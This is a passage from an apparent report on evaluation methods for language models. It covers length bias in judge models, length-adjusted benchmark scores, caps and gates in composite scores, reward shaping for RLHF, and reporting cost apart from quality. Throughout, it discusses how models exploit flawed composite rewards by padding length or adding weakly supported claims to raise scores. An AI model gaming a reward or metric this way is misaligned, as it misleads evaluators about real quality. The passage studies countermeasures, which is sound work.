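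The correction operates on the odds of winning, so the number of points it adds depends on the model's uncorrected win rate. It raised the original GPT-4 from 23.6% to 38.1%, a gain of 14.5 points, and Falcon 7B from 2.1% to 4.0%, a gain of 1.9 points. In both cases the odds roughly doubled.

### The length adjustment in HealthBench

The most prominent recent correction for length is the linear one used in HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of requests from clinicians. As in the other HealthBench benchmarks, a judge model grades answers to health questions against rubrics written by doctors. A longer answer has more chances to meet a rubric's positive criteria, whether or not the reader needed the extra material.

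OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that the company ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and derived from the results an adjustment that is linear in the length of the final response. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. On HealthBench Professional, each additional 500 characters costs 1.47 points out of 100, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. If s is the raw score on a scale from 0 to 1 and ℓ the length in characters, then

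adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2,000), with c = 2.94 × 10⁻⁵

A model whose answers average 4,400 characters loses 2,400 × c, or about 7.1 points out of 100. One that averages 3,100 characters loses about 3.2. The first therefore needs a raw lead of about 3.8 points to tie. Since the adjustment is linear, a model's overall penalty depends only on its average length, even if a few answers are much longer than the rest.

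The penalties for the other versions are 2.99 points per 500 characters for the main HealthBench, 3.92 for HealthBench Hard and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus. These are large enough to change rankings. The table shows the HealthBench Hard results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), using the corrected Astra values from late September.

| Model | Mean length in characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
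|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,199 | 34.3 | 32.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,697 | 34.2 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,289 | 33.8 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,923 | 31.4 | 32.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,751 | 31.1 | 33.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol moves from last place to second, and GPT-5.5 from third to last. But on HealthBench Professional, the five models keep the same order. GPT-5.5 loses the most, falling from 57.2 to 51.8 with an average of 3,818 characters, but it was already last.

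The adjustment can also account for much of a reported improvement. On the main HealthBench, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.6 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant after adjustment, but only 1.2 points higher before it. The other 2.4 points came from shorter answers, which averaged 1,514 characters compared with 1,922 for GPT-5.5 Instant. Shorter answers may benefit patients, but that is a different benefit from more accurate or more complete advice. OpenAI publishes the raw score, the adjusted score and the mean length together, so readers can see how much of the improvement came from length.

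A linear adjustment gives odd results far from the lengths used to fit it. Under the published formula, a blank answer to a HealthBench Hard question that met none of the rubric's criteria, positive or negative, would score 15.7 points just for being 2,000 characters below the reference length. By comparison, GPT-5.3 Instant averaged 20.2 after adjustment. The tanh in AlpacaEval's formula avoids this problem by limiting the effect of any difference in length.

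The adjustment also says little about cost, since it counts only the characters in the final response and ignores hidden reasoning tokens.

### When length carries content

Critics of statistical control worry most that it over-corrects. If longer answers score higher partly because they contain more of what people need, subtracting the whole effect of length also removes credit those answers deserve.

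The invented benchmark shows why the scores alone can't settle this. Length correlates at 0.5 with the accuracy grade and 0.3 with the style grade. Suppose first that the grades are right and longer answers really are better. Subtracting 0.34 for each standard deviation of length then makes the score a worse guide to both qualities, reducing the effective importance of accuracy from 73.5% to 48.5% and of style from 26.5% to 17.5%.

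Suppose instead that true accuracy and style are unrelated to length, and the judge adds 0.5 points to the accuracy grade and 0.3 points to the style grade for each standard deviation of length. This adds 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.34 points to the composite. The regression subtracts exactly this amount, so the adjusted score is the one the designer wanted. Both cases produce the same correlations and the same slope, so an evaluator needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as human verdicts on the same outputs.

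The human judgments that Hu and colleagues collected partly support the critics. A regression-based correction gave GPT-4's concise answers a win rate more than three times as high as people did, but most of that gap disappeared when people compared answers of similar length. The correction therefore estimates reasonably well how good the answers are for their length, but it is bad at predicting which answer people would choose.

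Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation that their method assumes an evaluator wants to compare the answers as if they were equally long. That assumption seems right for a developer who wants to know whether a new model is better or merely wordier.

The higher correlation with Chatbot Arena is harder for the critics to explain, because its visitors also see answers of different lengths and some presumably like long ones. The most likely explanation is that the judge favored long answers more than the visitors did and that developers had tuned their models to the judge, so removing the entire effect of length brought the ranking closer to the visitors' than leaving it in. This doesn't show that removing the entire effect was best. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a silver standard and acknowledge that its visitors may pay more attention to surface features than to whether an answer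 is true.

An evaluator with human verdicts could remove only the part of the judge's length preference that exceeds people's. This would mean fitting φ in the regression once for the judge and once for people, then replacing the judge's value with the human one instead of with zero. The weaker model in the earlier example had a raw win rate of 57% and a length-controlled one of 38%. If the human value of φ were two thirds of the judge's, roughly the ratio between the two preferences in PRIMEAPE, the model's win rate would be 50%. The amount removed can therefore determine which model comes out ahead. Partial removal also requires new human data, which makes the method much less appealing.

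### Correlation and cause

Removing the effect of length requires estimating it correctly, but regression on existing answers measures only the association between length and score. A model may write more on subjects it handles well. Its longest answers would then be its best, φ would be too high, and the correction would lower the model's score for answers that were better because of their content. If the model instead writes more when it handles a subject badly, φ would be too low and the correction too weak. The instruction term in AlpacaEval's regression helps only partly, because it measures how difficult each instruction is for the baseline, not for the model under test.

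OpenAI's procedure is better in this respect because it changes the verbosity setting and measures the effect on the score. If it compares runs of the same model on the same questions, neither question difficulty nor model ability can explain the slope. But a more verbose setting changes an answer's content as well as its length. A slope of 1.47 points per 500 characters could come from useful warnings, from criteria the model met by mentioning everything it could think of, or from both. OpenAI acknowledges that longer answers may be better when they contain valuable extra information, but it applies the same penalty whether or not they do.

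The prompts from Dubois and colleagues' verbosity test could provide a similar estimate for AlpacaEval, because they change the length of a model's answers while the model and the instructions stay the same. This estimate would share the weakness of OpenAI's, since telling a model to give more detail also changes the content of its answers.

### One slope for every task

A correction with a single slope assumes that extra length raises scores by the same amount everywhere. OpenAI's figures make this doubtful, since the penalty for HealthBench Hard is nearly 20 times the one for HealthBench Consensus. Part of the reason may be that Consensus scores are already around 95, so a longer answer can't raise them much. But HealthBench Hard also has a steeper slope than the main HealthBench, of which it is a subset.

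If the slope differs between sets of questions, it probably differs between questions within a set. Suppose half the questions in HealthBench Professional have a slope of zero and the other half a slope of 2.94 points per 500 characters, for an average of 1.47. If scores were adjusted by that average, an answer with 500 extra characters would lose 1.47 points on the first half, where the length had gained it nothing. On the second half, it would keep half of the 2.94 points it had gained from length. The errors cancel in the overall average if the extra length is the same on both halves, but a model that writes more only on the second half would still gain from length.

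In some conversations, extra detail may do harm that a general slope doesn't reflect. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 tends to give longer and more detailed responses than is desirable in some harm-reduction contexts, where the aim is to make risky behaviour less dangerous. A judge that can recognise such cases is much better than a deduction of a point or two for length.

A separate slope for each type of task would be more accurate, but each would be estimated from fewer answers. AlpacaEval's regression gives each model its own slope, φ, but applies it to all 805 instructions. Dubois and colleagues tested their method only on AlpacaEval's fairly simple English instructions, with one judge prompt. In PRIMEAPE, people preferred the longer answer much more often in Hindi than in English, so a slope fitted to English answers might over-correct in Hindi.

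### Formatting and other habits

Features other than length can also sway a judge. Dubois and colleagues mention lists and a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, and point out that an evaluator can add terms for such features to the regression. Each term must be zero when the two answers do not differ and change sign when they swap places, so that the result still behaves like a win rate.

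Chatbot Arena's operators adopted this approach for human votes and called it style control. The statistical model that turns votes into ratings includes terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. An AI model's style-controlled rating estimates how it would do against a rival whose answers had the same length and formatting. AlpacaEval's correction applies to a judge model's predictions of human preferences, whereas style control adjusts the human preferences themselves. If visitors vote for lists because lists make instructions easier to follow, controlling for lists removes a real advantage.

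Adding terms also makes the estimates less certain when the features occur together. Long answers usually have more headings and lists, so it may be hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of formatting. The regression can control only for measured features, so a confident tone or flattery would still affect the score unless the evaluator found a way to count it.

Length control also does not remove a judge's preference for particular models. Mistral Large had a length-controlled win rate of 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and 45.5% when it judged its own answers. Some of that increase arose because Mistral Large gave every challenger a higher win rate than GPT-4 Turbo did, raising Claude 3 Opus from 40.4% to 47.5% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 19.3% to 28.9%. Mistral Large's own gain of 12.8 points was still the largest, although the order of the five models stayed the same.

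## The view that the formula should stop any component from carrying the score

Better weights and length control both keep the weighted sum, which critics think is the source of the problem. A weighted sum is compensatory, meaning a high value on one component can make up for a low value on another. That is reasonable when people would accept the trade, as a reader might put up with clumsy sentences in a fuller explanation. It is much less so when one component is a count, because a model can almost always write more. Changing the weights only changes how many extra words make up for a mistake. A linear length adjustment can even reverse the trade so that brevity makes up for mistakes, as with the blank HealthBench Hard answer that would still earn points. Critics would instead use a formula that rules out some trades.

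### Two answers under six formulas

Suppose a composite has three equally weighted components, each scored from 0 to 1. Answer P scores 0.9 for correctness, 0.8 for clarity and 0.3 for word count. Answer Q scores 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0. Q gets half its facts wrong, but its length gives it a higher arithmetic mean, 0.70 against P's 0.67.

A common suggestion is to replace the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean, which for three components is the cube root of their product. A component near zero then pulls the whole score towards zero, however high the others are. But in this case the geometric mean also prefers Q, and by a wider margin:

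P: (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3)^(1/3) = 0.60

Q: (0.5 × 0.6 × 1.0)^(1/3) = 0.67

P scores lowest on word count, so the geometric mean penalises it most there. Adding enough text to raise P's word-count score from 0.3 to 0.4 would raise its arithmetic mean by 0.03 and its geometric mean by 0.06. The geometric mean penalises a low score on any component, including a proxy on which a low score is harmless. Scoring each answer by its lowest component is stricter still, and also ranks Q above P.

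A cap is a level above which more of a component adds nothing to the score. If 0.3 is enough length for this question, the designer can replace the count x with min(x/0.3, 1). Both answers then get full marks for length, and P scores 0.90 to Q's 0.70. A gate is a condition that an output must meet before other components count. A gate that requires correctness of at least 0.7 excludes Q.

| Formula | P | Q |
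|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Lowest component | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Arithmetic mean, count capped at 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean, count capped at 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Arithmetic mean, correctness of at least 0.7 required | 0.67 | excluded |

The cap and the gate work here because the designer has said which component is the proxy and which is essential. Each prevents a wrong ranking that the other allows. With only the cap, an answer with correctness of 0.5 and perfect clarity scores 0.83 and beats one with correctness of 0.9 and clarity of 0.5, which scores 0.80. With only the gate, an answer that just passes, with 0.7 for correctness, 0.6 for clarity and 1.0 for length, scores 0.77 and beats P.

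A cap also reduces how often length can affect a ranking. In the invented benchmark, raw token counts accounted for 97% of the score's variance. If the designer keeps the weights but caps the length component so that nine in ten answers get full marks for it and the tenth gets 0.6, length accounts for 24% of the variance, assuming the components are uncorrelated. In 81% of randomly chosen pairs, both answers get full marks for length, so it doesn't affect which one ranks higher.

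### A penalty for uneven profiles

The Mazziotta–Pareto index, which statisticians designed for measures such as quality of life, keeps the arithmetic mean but subtracts a penalty when a unit's components are far apart. It first rescales every component to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. For a unit whose rescaled components have mean M and standard deviation S, the index is

M − S × (S/M) = M − S²/M

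A unit that is one standard deviation above average on two components and two below on the third has values of 110, 110 and 80. Their mean is 100 and their variance is 200, so the index is 98. A unit with 100 on all three components has an index of 100. The 2-point penalty is mild, because raising any one component by about six points, or 0.6 standard deviations, would add as much to the mean.

The index suits components that can't replace one another, such as health and income, where a shortage of either is bad. A low word count isn't necessarily a fault. If the same formula is applied directly to the 0–1 values of P and Q, P drops to 0.56 and Q to 0.63, which doubles the gap between them. P loses more because its length score is further from its other scores than any of Q's scores is from the rest. With the count capped at 0.3, P scores 0.89 and Q still scores 0.63. Like the geometric mean,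 the penalty works only after the designer has decided how much length is enough.

### Penalising only texts that are too short

Machine translation has had a formula that treats length in this one-sided way since 2002. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, compared a machine's translation with translations by professionals. Their score, BLEU, is

BLEU = BP × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4)

where pₙ is the share of the machine's n-word sequences that also occur in a reference translation. To stop repetition from paying, BLEU credits a word only as often as it occurs in a reference. A "translation" consisting of the word "the" seven times gets 2/7 for single words if the reference contains "the" twice.

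These shares measure precision, so on their own they would favour a translation that gave a few safe words and left out the rest. The brevity penalty, BP, prevents this. If c is the length of the machine's text and r is the reference length, then

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Under BLEU's brevity penalty, a text 10% shorter than the reference keeps 89% of its score, and one half as long keeps 37%. A text twice as long gets no bonus, and its extra words usually lower its precision because they match nothing in the reference. A text therefore needs enough length to avoid the penalty, but length can't make up for wrong words. BLEU calculates the penalty over a whole set of sentences, so a translator can be brief in one sentence and fuller in another.

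This design depends on a reference of about the right length. A request to explain vaccines has no such reference, so an evaluator needs another way to decide when an answer is long enough.

### Counting facts only up to K

Evaluators who check the facts in long answers usually set a number of facts that counts as enough. Their software splits an answer into separate claims and looks for evidence for each. If the evidence supports S of T claims, precision is P = S/T. An answer with a single safe claim would have perfect precision, so the score also needs recall, a measure of how much the answer covers. Nobody can list every true fact that might belong in a biography, so recall counts supported claims up to a fixed number, K:

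R = min(S/K, 1)

*VERISCORE* (2024) combines the two in a formula from an earlier system called SAFE:

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

With K = 20, an answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.90, while one with 28 out of 40 scores 0.82. The second answer has ten more supported claims, but only two of them add to recall, and its 12 unsupported claims reduce its precision.

Below the cap, where S is no more than K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K), and length can still make up for errors. An answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.67. One with 16 supported claims out of 24 scores 0.73, even though a third of its claims lack support. Adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its probability of being supported is greater than half the current score, so the ten-claim answer would gain from any claim with more than a one-in-three chance of being supported. Once an answer reaches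 the cap, a new claim helps only if it is roughly as reliable as the existing ones.

The choice of K therefore determines the point at which guessing stops raising the score. *VERISCORE* sets K for each type of task to the median number of claims in all the models' answers, so adding wordy models to the comparison raises K and changes the scores of answers that haven't changed. An answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.75 if K is 20 and 0.60 if K is 30. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) notes that a suitable K can be hard to choose and that the resulting score doesn't identify which facts are missing.

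K is not arbitrary when the task supplies the facts. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), a model receives a list of claims and has to write a text that includes all of them and no others. K is the length of the list, and recall counts only claims from the list, so a true fact from elsewhere can't make up for a missing claim.

In most other uses of the formula, one component can carry the score. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, compared five methods of training models to be more factual, using F1@K with K set to 20 for biographies and 19 for other instructions. They note that such a score credits any claim supported by evidence, even if the claim doesn't answer the question. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. The choice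 of K, the source of evidence and the judge model each changed the results more than any of the five training methods did.

One of those methods, FactGRPO, uses diminishing returns instead of a cap. The precision part of its reward is S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. If 80% of claims are supported, this gives 0.67 for five claims, 0.76 for 20 and 0.78 for 50, so adding claims at that rate keeps raising the score, but by less and less. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. But the incentive to write more seems to have been weak. When they repeated a tenth of the original training, the number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.1 to 10.9.

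### Turning narrow wins into ties

An evaluator can also limit the effect of length in head-to-head comparisons, even though they have no count to cap. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses a judge model to compare answers to 1,024 requests from real chatbot users. A model earns 1 point for an answer that is much better than a baseline's, 0.5 for one that is slightly better and 0 for a tie, and it loses the same amounts for worse answers. *WildBench* counts a slight win as a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters (K), but it counts a much better answer as a win at any length.

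The rule is based on the assumption that length is more likely to have decided a close comparison than a clear one. It can lower a score severely. Suppose a model always writes answers 600 characters longer than the baseline's, narrowly winning 60% of the comparisons and narrowly losing the rest. Its average reward is 0.10. With a threshold of K = 500 characters, all its wins become ties while its losses remain, and the average falls to −0.20. If its answers were only 499 characters longer, the average would stay at 0.10.

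Lin and colleagues tried five settings, including one that disabled the rule, and chose 500 characters because it gave the highest correlation with Chatbot Arena's ratings. They take this as evidence that the rule reduces length bias, but their figures show only a tiny effect. Across 14 models, the ordinary correlation rose from 0.973 without the rule to 0.976 with it, while the rank correlation fell from 0.978 to 0.974. Among the top six models, the correlation was 0.984 either way. The judge may already have been less prone to length bias because it used a checklist for each request. Two models whose answers averaged just under 3,000 characters finished 5th and 33rd out of 40, so length did not dominate the scores, though it could still have had a smaller effect.

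These results come from models of 2024 or earlier, but it is still useful that visitors to the leaderboard can set the threshold K themselves. Someone who wants short answers can choose a low K and see a ranking that reflects that preference.

### Transforming rewards before adding them

The same formulas matter more when a composite is used for training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earn a high reward. If the reward is a sum, the model can raise it through whichever component is easiest to increase.

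Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, looked for a way to add rewards without letting a high one make up for a low one. Reward models usually express preferences as log-odds, which have no upper limit. Raising an answer's chance of beating a reference answer from 90% to 99% adds about as much reward as raising it from 99% to 99.9%, though a reader would hardly notice the second improvement.

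Their solution is to subtract the reference answer's reward, turn the difference into a probability with the logistic function σ, and take the logarithm before adding:

u = Σ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢ,ref)

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward for property i, and rᵢ,ref is the reference's. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so if the judgements of the different properties are independent for a given answer, u is the log-probability that the answer beats the reference on every property.

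Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good enough on each of two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Another has a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. Both answers' log-odds add up to 4.39, so the plain sum scores them equally. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, and the transformed reward ranks the balanced answer higher.

Wang and colleagues trained a small Google model to be both helpful and harmless. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums, which also tested it against better weights. The transformed sum more often produced answers that beat the original model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. In separate tests with one property at a time, the transformation also reduced two habits that had earned high rewards, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional. Other language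 models evaluated the answers, and all of them are now old.

A product of probabilities ranks answers in the same order as their geometric mean, so this method has the same weakness. If one of the rewards measured length, a short but sufficient answer could be penalised as heavily as P was. A low reference for length could avoid this by acting as a soft cap, because the transformed reward rises almost in a straight line below the reference and flattens above it. An answer whose length reward was 3 above the reference would count as 95% likely to be long enough.

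The method depends on choosing good references. For helpfulness alone, Wang and colleagues used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the original model's rewards on each prompt. When they used zero as the reference for every prompt, the results were worse than with no transformation.

### Keeping a component within its useful range

A cap stops rewarding a component beyond some level, but the component may keep rising because other parts of the reward push it up. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tried to hold each component at the level where it stopped being useful.

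Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One component of the reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same purpose, such as asking a question. When training raised either component alone, an evaluation score based on other automatic measures rose to a turning point, which they call a proxy point, and then fell. Because the two components were correlated, the best pair of levels differed from the two proxy points found separately. A designer who caps correlated components one at a time could therefore set both caps at the wrong level.

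The constrained method then looks for a balance in

v₀ + Σ μᵢ(vᵢ − θᵢ)

where v₀ rewards staying close to the original model, vᵢ is the average value of component i, and θᵢ is its proxy point. The weights μᵢ change during training. When a component is below its target, its weight rises, and when it is above, the weight falls. In the version that aims to hit the targets exactly, a weight can become negative, so the model loses reward for exceeding the target.

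That version performed best by the end of training, and it held up better than an ordinary weighted reward when training ran three times as long. A version closer to a simple cap, which maximised the weighted sum while keeping each component below its limit, did worse than the other constrained versions. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low also reduced performance.

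Finding those targets requires some way to measure the quality that the components are supposed to represent. Here the evaluation score was a set of automatic measures, which could be calculated as often as needed. With human graders, the search would cost much more. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a single reward model, which has no components to balance, so it can't confirm the result for composites. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, still lists limiting and reshaping rewards among the countermeasures.

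### Rewarding length only when the answer is correct

More recent evidence comes from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly and briefly. Unlike a word count, its length component rewards short answers, but it raises the same problem because a model can change the length of its answers much more easily than it can improve at mathematics.

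GRPO, a popular training method, generates several answers to a question and compares their total rewards by subtracting the group's mean from each total and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, GRPO assigns them −0.71 and 0.71. It assigns the same values if the second answer earns both rewards, so training gives no extra weight to meeting both goals.

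GDPO, the proposed alternative, normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. The answer that earns both rewards gets 1.41 instead of 0.71. A second normalisation across the whole training batch keeps the totals on a stable scale.

In the mathematics experiments, an answer earned one reward for being correct and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. With the small model DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, both GRPO and GDPO reached an almost perfect length reward within about 100 training steps, while correctness dipped. Correctness recovered better under GDPO, and under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

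Liu and colleagues then tested whether a lower weight on length would make a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, put correctness first. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many answers exceeded the length limit, and the number clearly rose only at 0.25. They attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the two goals.

Separate normalisation may contribute to the problem. Suppose a group has 16 answers, eight of which are correct, and only one answer, which is correct, exceeds the length limit. The length scores hardly vary, so dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the penalty for that answer. The table shows the totals GDPO would give two of the answers before the batch step.

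| Length reward | Long, correct answer | Short, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | −2.78 | −0.72 |
| Weight 0.5 | −0.91 | −0.84 |
| Weight 0.25 | 0.03 | −0.91 |
| Weight 1, only for correct answers | 0.11 | −1.82 |

With a weight of 1 or 0.5, training would discourage the correct answer more than the wrong one. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO doesn't normalise the rewards separately but responded to the weights in much the same way.

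The last row shows a conditional reward, which gates one component. An answer earns the length reward only if it is both within the limit and correct. If r is the easier reward and s the harder one, the conditional reward is r when s reaches a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Applying this to the word counts of P and Q with a correctness threshold of 0.7 would leave P at 0.67 and reduce Q to 0.37, because Q would keep its marks for correctness and clarity but earn nothing for length.

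The next table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B as percentages. Of the five mathematics benchmarks, AIME is the second hardest for this model, after Minerva. The averages use the five published results.

| Training | AIME: correct | AIME: over the limit | Average: correct | Average: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 | 68.0 | 54.2 |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2 | 2.1 | 68.3 | 0.9 |
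| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1 | 0.2 | 68.9 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3 | 29.2 | 68.3 | 10.7 |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7 | 12.3 | 70.3 | 4.9 |

With the ordinary length reward, both methods made the model's answers much shorter but less accurate on AIME. With the conditional reward, GDPO raised AIME accuracy above its original level, but more answers exceeded the length limit. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the conditional reward raised accuracy by 1.4 points with GDPO and hardly at all with GRPO. Much of the GDPO gain came from a 4.6-point rise on AIME, which had only 30 problems, so that rise amounts to between one and two problems. The conditional reward also made the effect of the weights more predictable, as lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the share of answers over the limit.

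Making one component conditional on correctness doesn't stop the others, which can still lower it. In a coding experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to programs that passed every test, then added a third reward for running without errors, which a program could earn even if its output was wrong. With GDPO, adding the third reward reduced the share of programs with such errors on all four benchmarks, with the largest drop from 13.2% to 2.5%. But the share of tests passed also fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 points.

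Developers have used GDPO for other tasks, including rewriting prompts for image generators in *APE* (2026) and training a search agent in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026). This suggests that separate normalisation is practical, but it does not independently confirm that conditional rewards protect correctness.

### The costs of thresholds

Caps and gates require a designer to choose thresholds instead of weights, and the thresholds can be just as hard to defend. A limit of 4,000 tokens that is generous for simple arithmetic is tight for a competition problem. A cap of 0.3 is no better justified than a weight of 0.2 unless the designer bases the cap on the task, as with a supplied list of facts, or on human judgements of when an answer is complete.

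Gates also turn small differences into large ones. Suppose correctness is the share of ten facts that an answer gets right, and the gate requires seven. A model that gets each fact right 75% of the time, independently of the others, fails the gate on 22% of its answers. One that gets each fact right 65% of the time passes on 51%. The gate would therefore exclude many answers from the better model while passing answers from the weaker one. Checking more facts would reduce these errors but cost more.

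A designer can avoid the jump by multiplying by correctness instead of setting a gate. If the score is correctness times the average of clarity and word count, P gets 0.50 and Q gets 0.40. But the answer that scored 0.7 for correctness, 0.6 for clarity and 1.0 for length gets 0.56, which beats P. Without a threshold, a high length score can again partly make up for lower scores on the other components.

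A cap removes real differences above it from the score. If a question has 30 important facts and K is 20, an answer that covers all 30 gets no more credit for recall than one that covers 20. GDPO's length reward can hide differences in cost in the same way. Correct answers of 500 and 4,000 tokens earn the same amount, although at $20 per million output tokens the first costs 1 cent and the second costs 8 cents. Wrong answers earn a conditional reward of zero at any length.

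Capping a count doesn't change how length affects a judge model's grades on the other components. A cap so low that every answer reaches it produces the same ranking as deleting the length term. In the invented benchmark, deleting that term left much of length's influence in place.

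## The view that length and cost belong outside the quality score

A cap on length can hide large differences in cost between correct answers, but some evaluators see no reason to fix this in the formula. They argue that adding quality and cost together hides both what a buyer got and what the buyer paid. Suppose a composite gives quality a weight of 0.7 and cheapness a weight of 0.3. A system with 0.9 for quality and 0.2 for cheapness scores 0.69, and so does one with 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for cheapness. A hospital and a student would probably choose differently between the two, but they couldn't tell the systems apart from the score alone.

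Prices can also change while outputs stay the same. The price of OpenAI's o3 model fell by 80% after its release. On a composite that includes cost, o3's score would have improved even if every answer had been identical.

### Two axes and the Pareto frontier

The usual alternative is to plot quality on one axis and cost on the other. The table gives four invented systems.

| System | Cost per task | Tasks done correctly | On the frontier |
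|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 cent | 30% | yes |
| B | 5 cents | 90% | yes |
| C | 6 cents | 70% | no |
| D | 20 cents | 94% | yes |

B is both cheaper and more accurate than C, so a buyer who cares only about cost and accuracy has no reason to choose C. No system beats A, B or D on one of these measures without doing worse on the other, so these three make up the Pareto frontier.

A buyer could also send half the tasks to A and half to B, and get 60% of them right for an average of 3 cents. A fifth system that got 50% right for 3 cents would be a poor choice, even though neither A nor B is both more accurate and cheaper. For this reason, some evaluators include mixtures of systems when they draw the frontier.

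Two-axis reporting does not correct the quality score. Moving the word count to a separate column has the same effect on the score as deleting the length term, and in the invented benchmark that deletion left much of length's influence in place. An evaluator who uses a judge model therefore still has to check whether the model favours long answers.

### Why dividing quality by cost doesn't help

Dividing quality by cost can rank a worse system above a better one, even though the ratio seems to combine the two axes without any weights. A, with a quality of 0.3 for one cent, gets 0.30 for each cent spent, while B, with 0.9 for five cents, gets only 0.18. C gets 0.12 and D gets 0.05, so the ratio also puts C, which nobody should buy, above D, the most accurate system. A fifth system that was right 2% of the time for a twentieth of a cent would get 0.40 and rank first.

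In a ratio of quality to cost, halving the cost always makes up for halving the quality. That would be reasonable if a buyer could add units of quality together, but three answers that each cover 30% of a subject may all cover the same 30%.

### Cost per accepted result

A better approach is to decide first which results are good enough, then work out what it costs to get one. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define this for a model and a problem as

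v = C/R

where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, a buyer needs 1/R of them on average, so v includes the cost of the failures. If R is zero, v is infinite.

This measure inverts the earlier ratio, and whether that fixes the problem depends on what A's score of 0.3 means. If every answer from A covers 30% of the necessary facts and the threshold is 70%, A never produces an acceptable answer and is ruled out. If A gets 30% of tasks completely right, an accepted result costs 3.3 cents from A and 5.6 cents from B, so A still ranks higher. A could be the right choice for code when automatic tests can reject the failures at almost no cost.

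A stops being the cheaper choice when reviewing each result costs more than one cent. If a review costs r cents, an accepted result costs (1 + r)/0.3 cents from A and (5 + r)/0.9 cents from B, and the two are equal at r = 1. The table assumes that each review costs 10 cents and always catches a failure.

| System | Quality per cent spent | Cost per accepted result, no review | Cost per accepted result, with review |
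|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 3.3 cents | 36.7 cents |
| B | 0.18 | 5.6 cents | 16.7 cents |
| C | 0.12 | 8.6 cents | 22.9 cents |
| D | 0.05 | 21.3 cents | 31.9 cents |

Review can also take up most of the time a fast model saves. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations. In one workflow they analysed, an expert reviews a model's draft, asks for another if it is unsatisfactory, and does the task personally if none is good enough. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the figures for OpenAI's GPT-5. An expert needed 404 minutes for the average task, GPT-5 drafted it in about 4.5 minutes, and a review took 109 minutes. Graders rated 39% of the drafts better than the expert's own work. If only those count as acceptable, an accepted result takes (4.5 + 109)/0.39 = 291 minutes. That is only 1.39 times as fast as the expert working alone,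 although the model drafts about 90 times as fast.

Both inputs may be too pessimistic. The 109 minutes come from grading sessions in which experts compared at least two pieces of work, so reviewing a single draft may take less time. A draft can also be usable without being better than an expert's.

*Reporting Cost, Latency, and Failure Together*, from the AI Research Center, proposes a similar measure for whole services. It divides the total cost, including retries and any human review in the stated scope, by the number of acceptable completions, and it asks evaluators to define "acceptable" before they see the results. The proposal guards against the common mistake of calculating cost from all requests, speed from only the requests that returned something, and quality from only the answers that the grading software could read. The Center has not validated its proposal as a benchmark.

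The definition of "acceptable" can change the cost per accepted result. In *ShellBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday tasks, 9.9% of the attempts that met every correctness criterion still failed a safety requirement. Counting those attempts as accepted would make each accepted result look about 10% cheaper.

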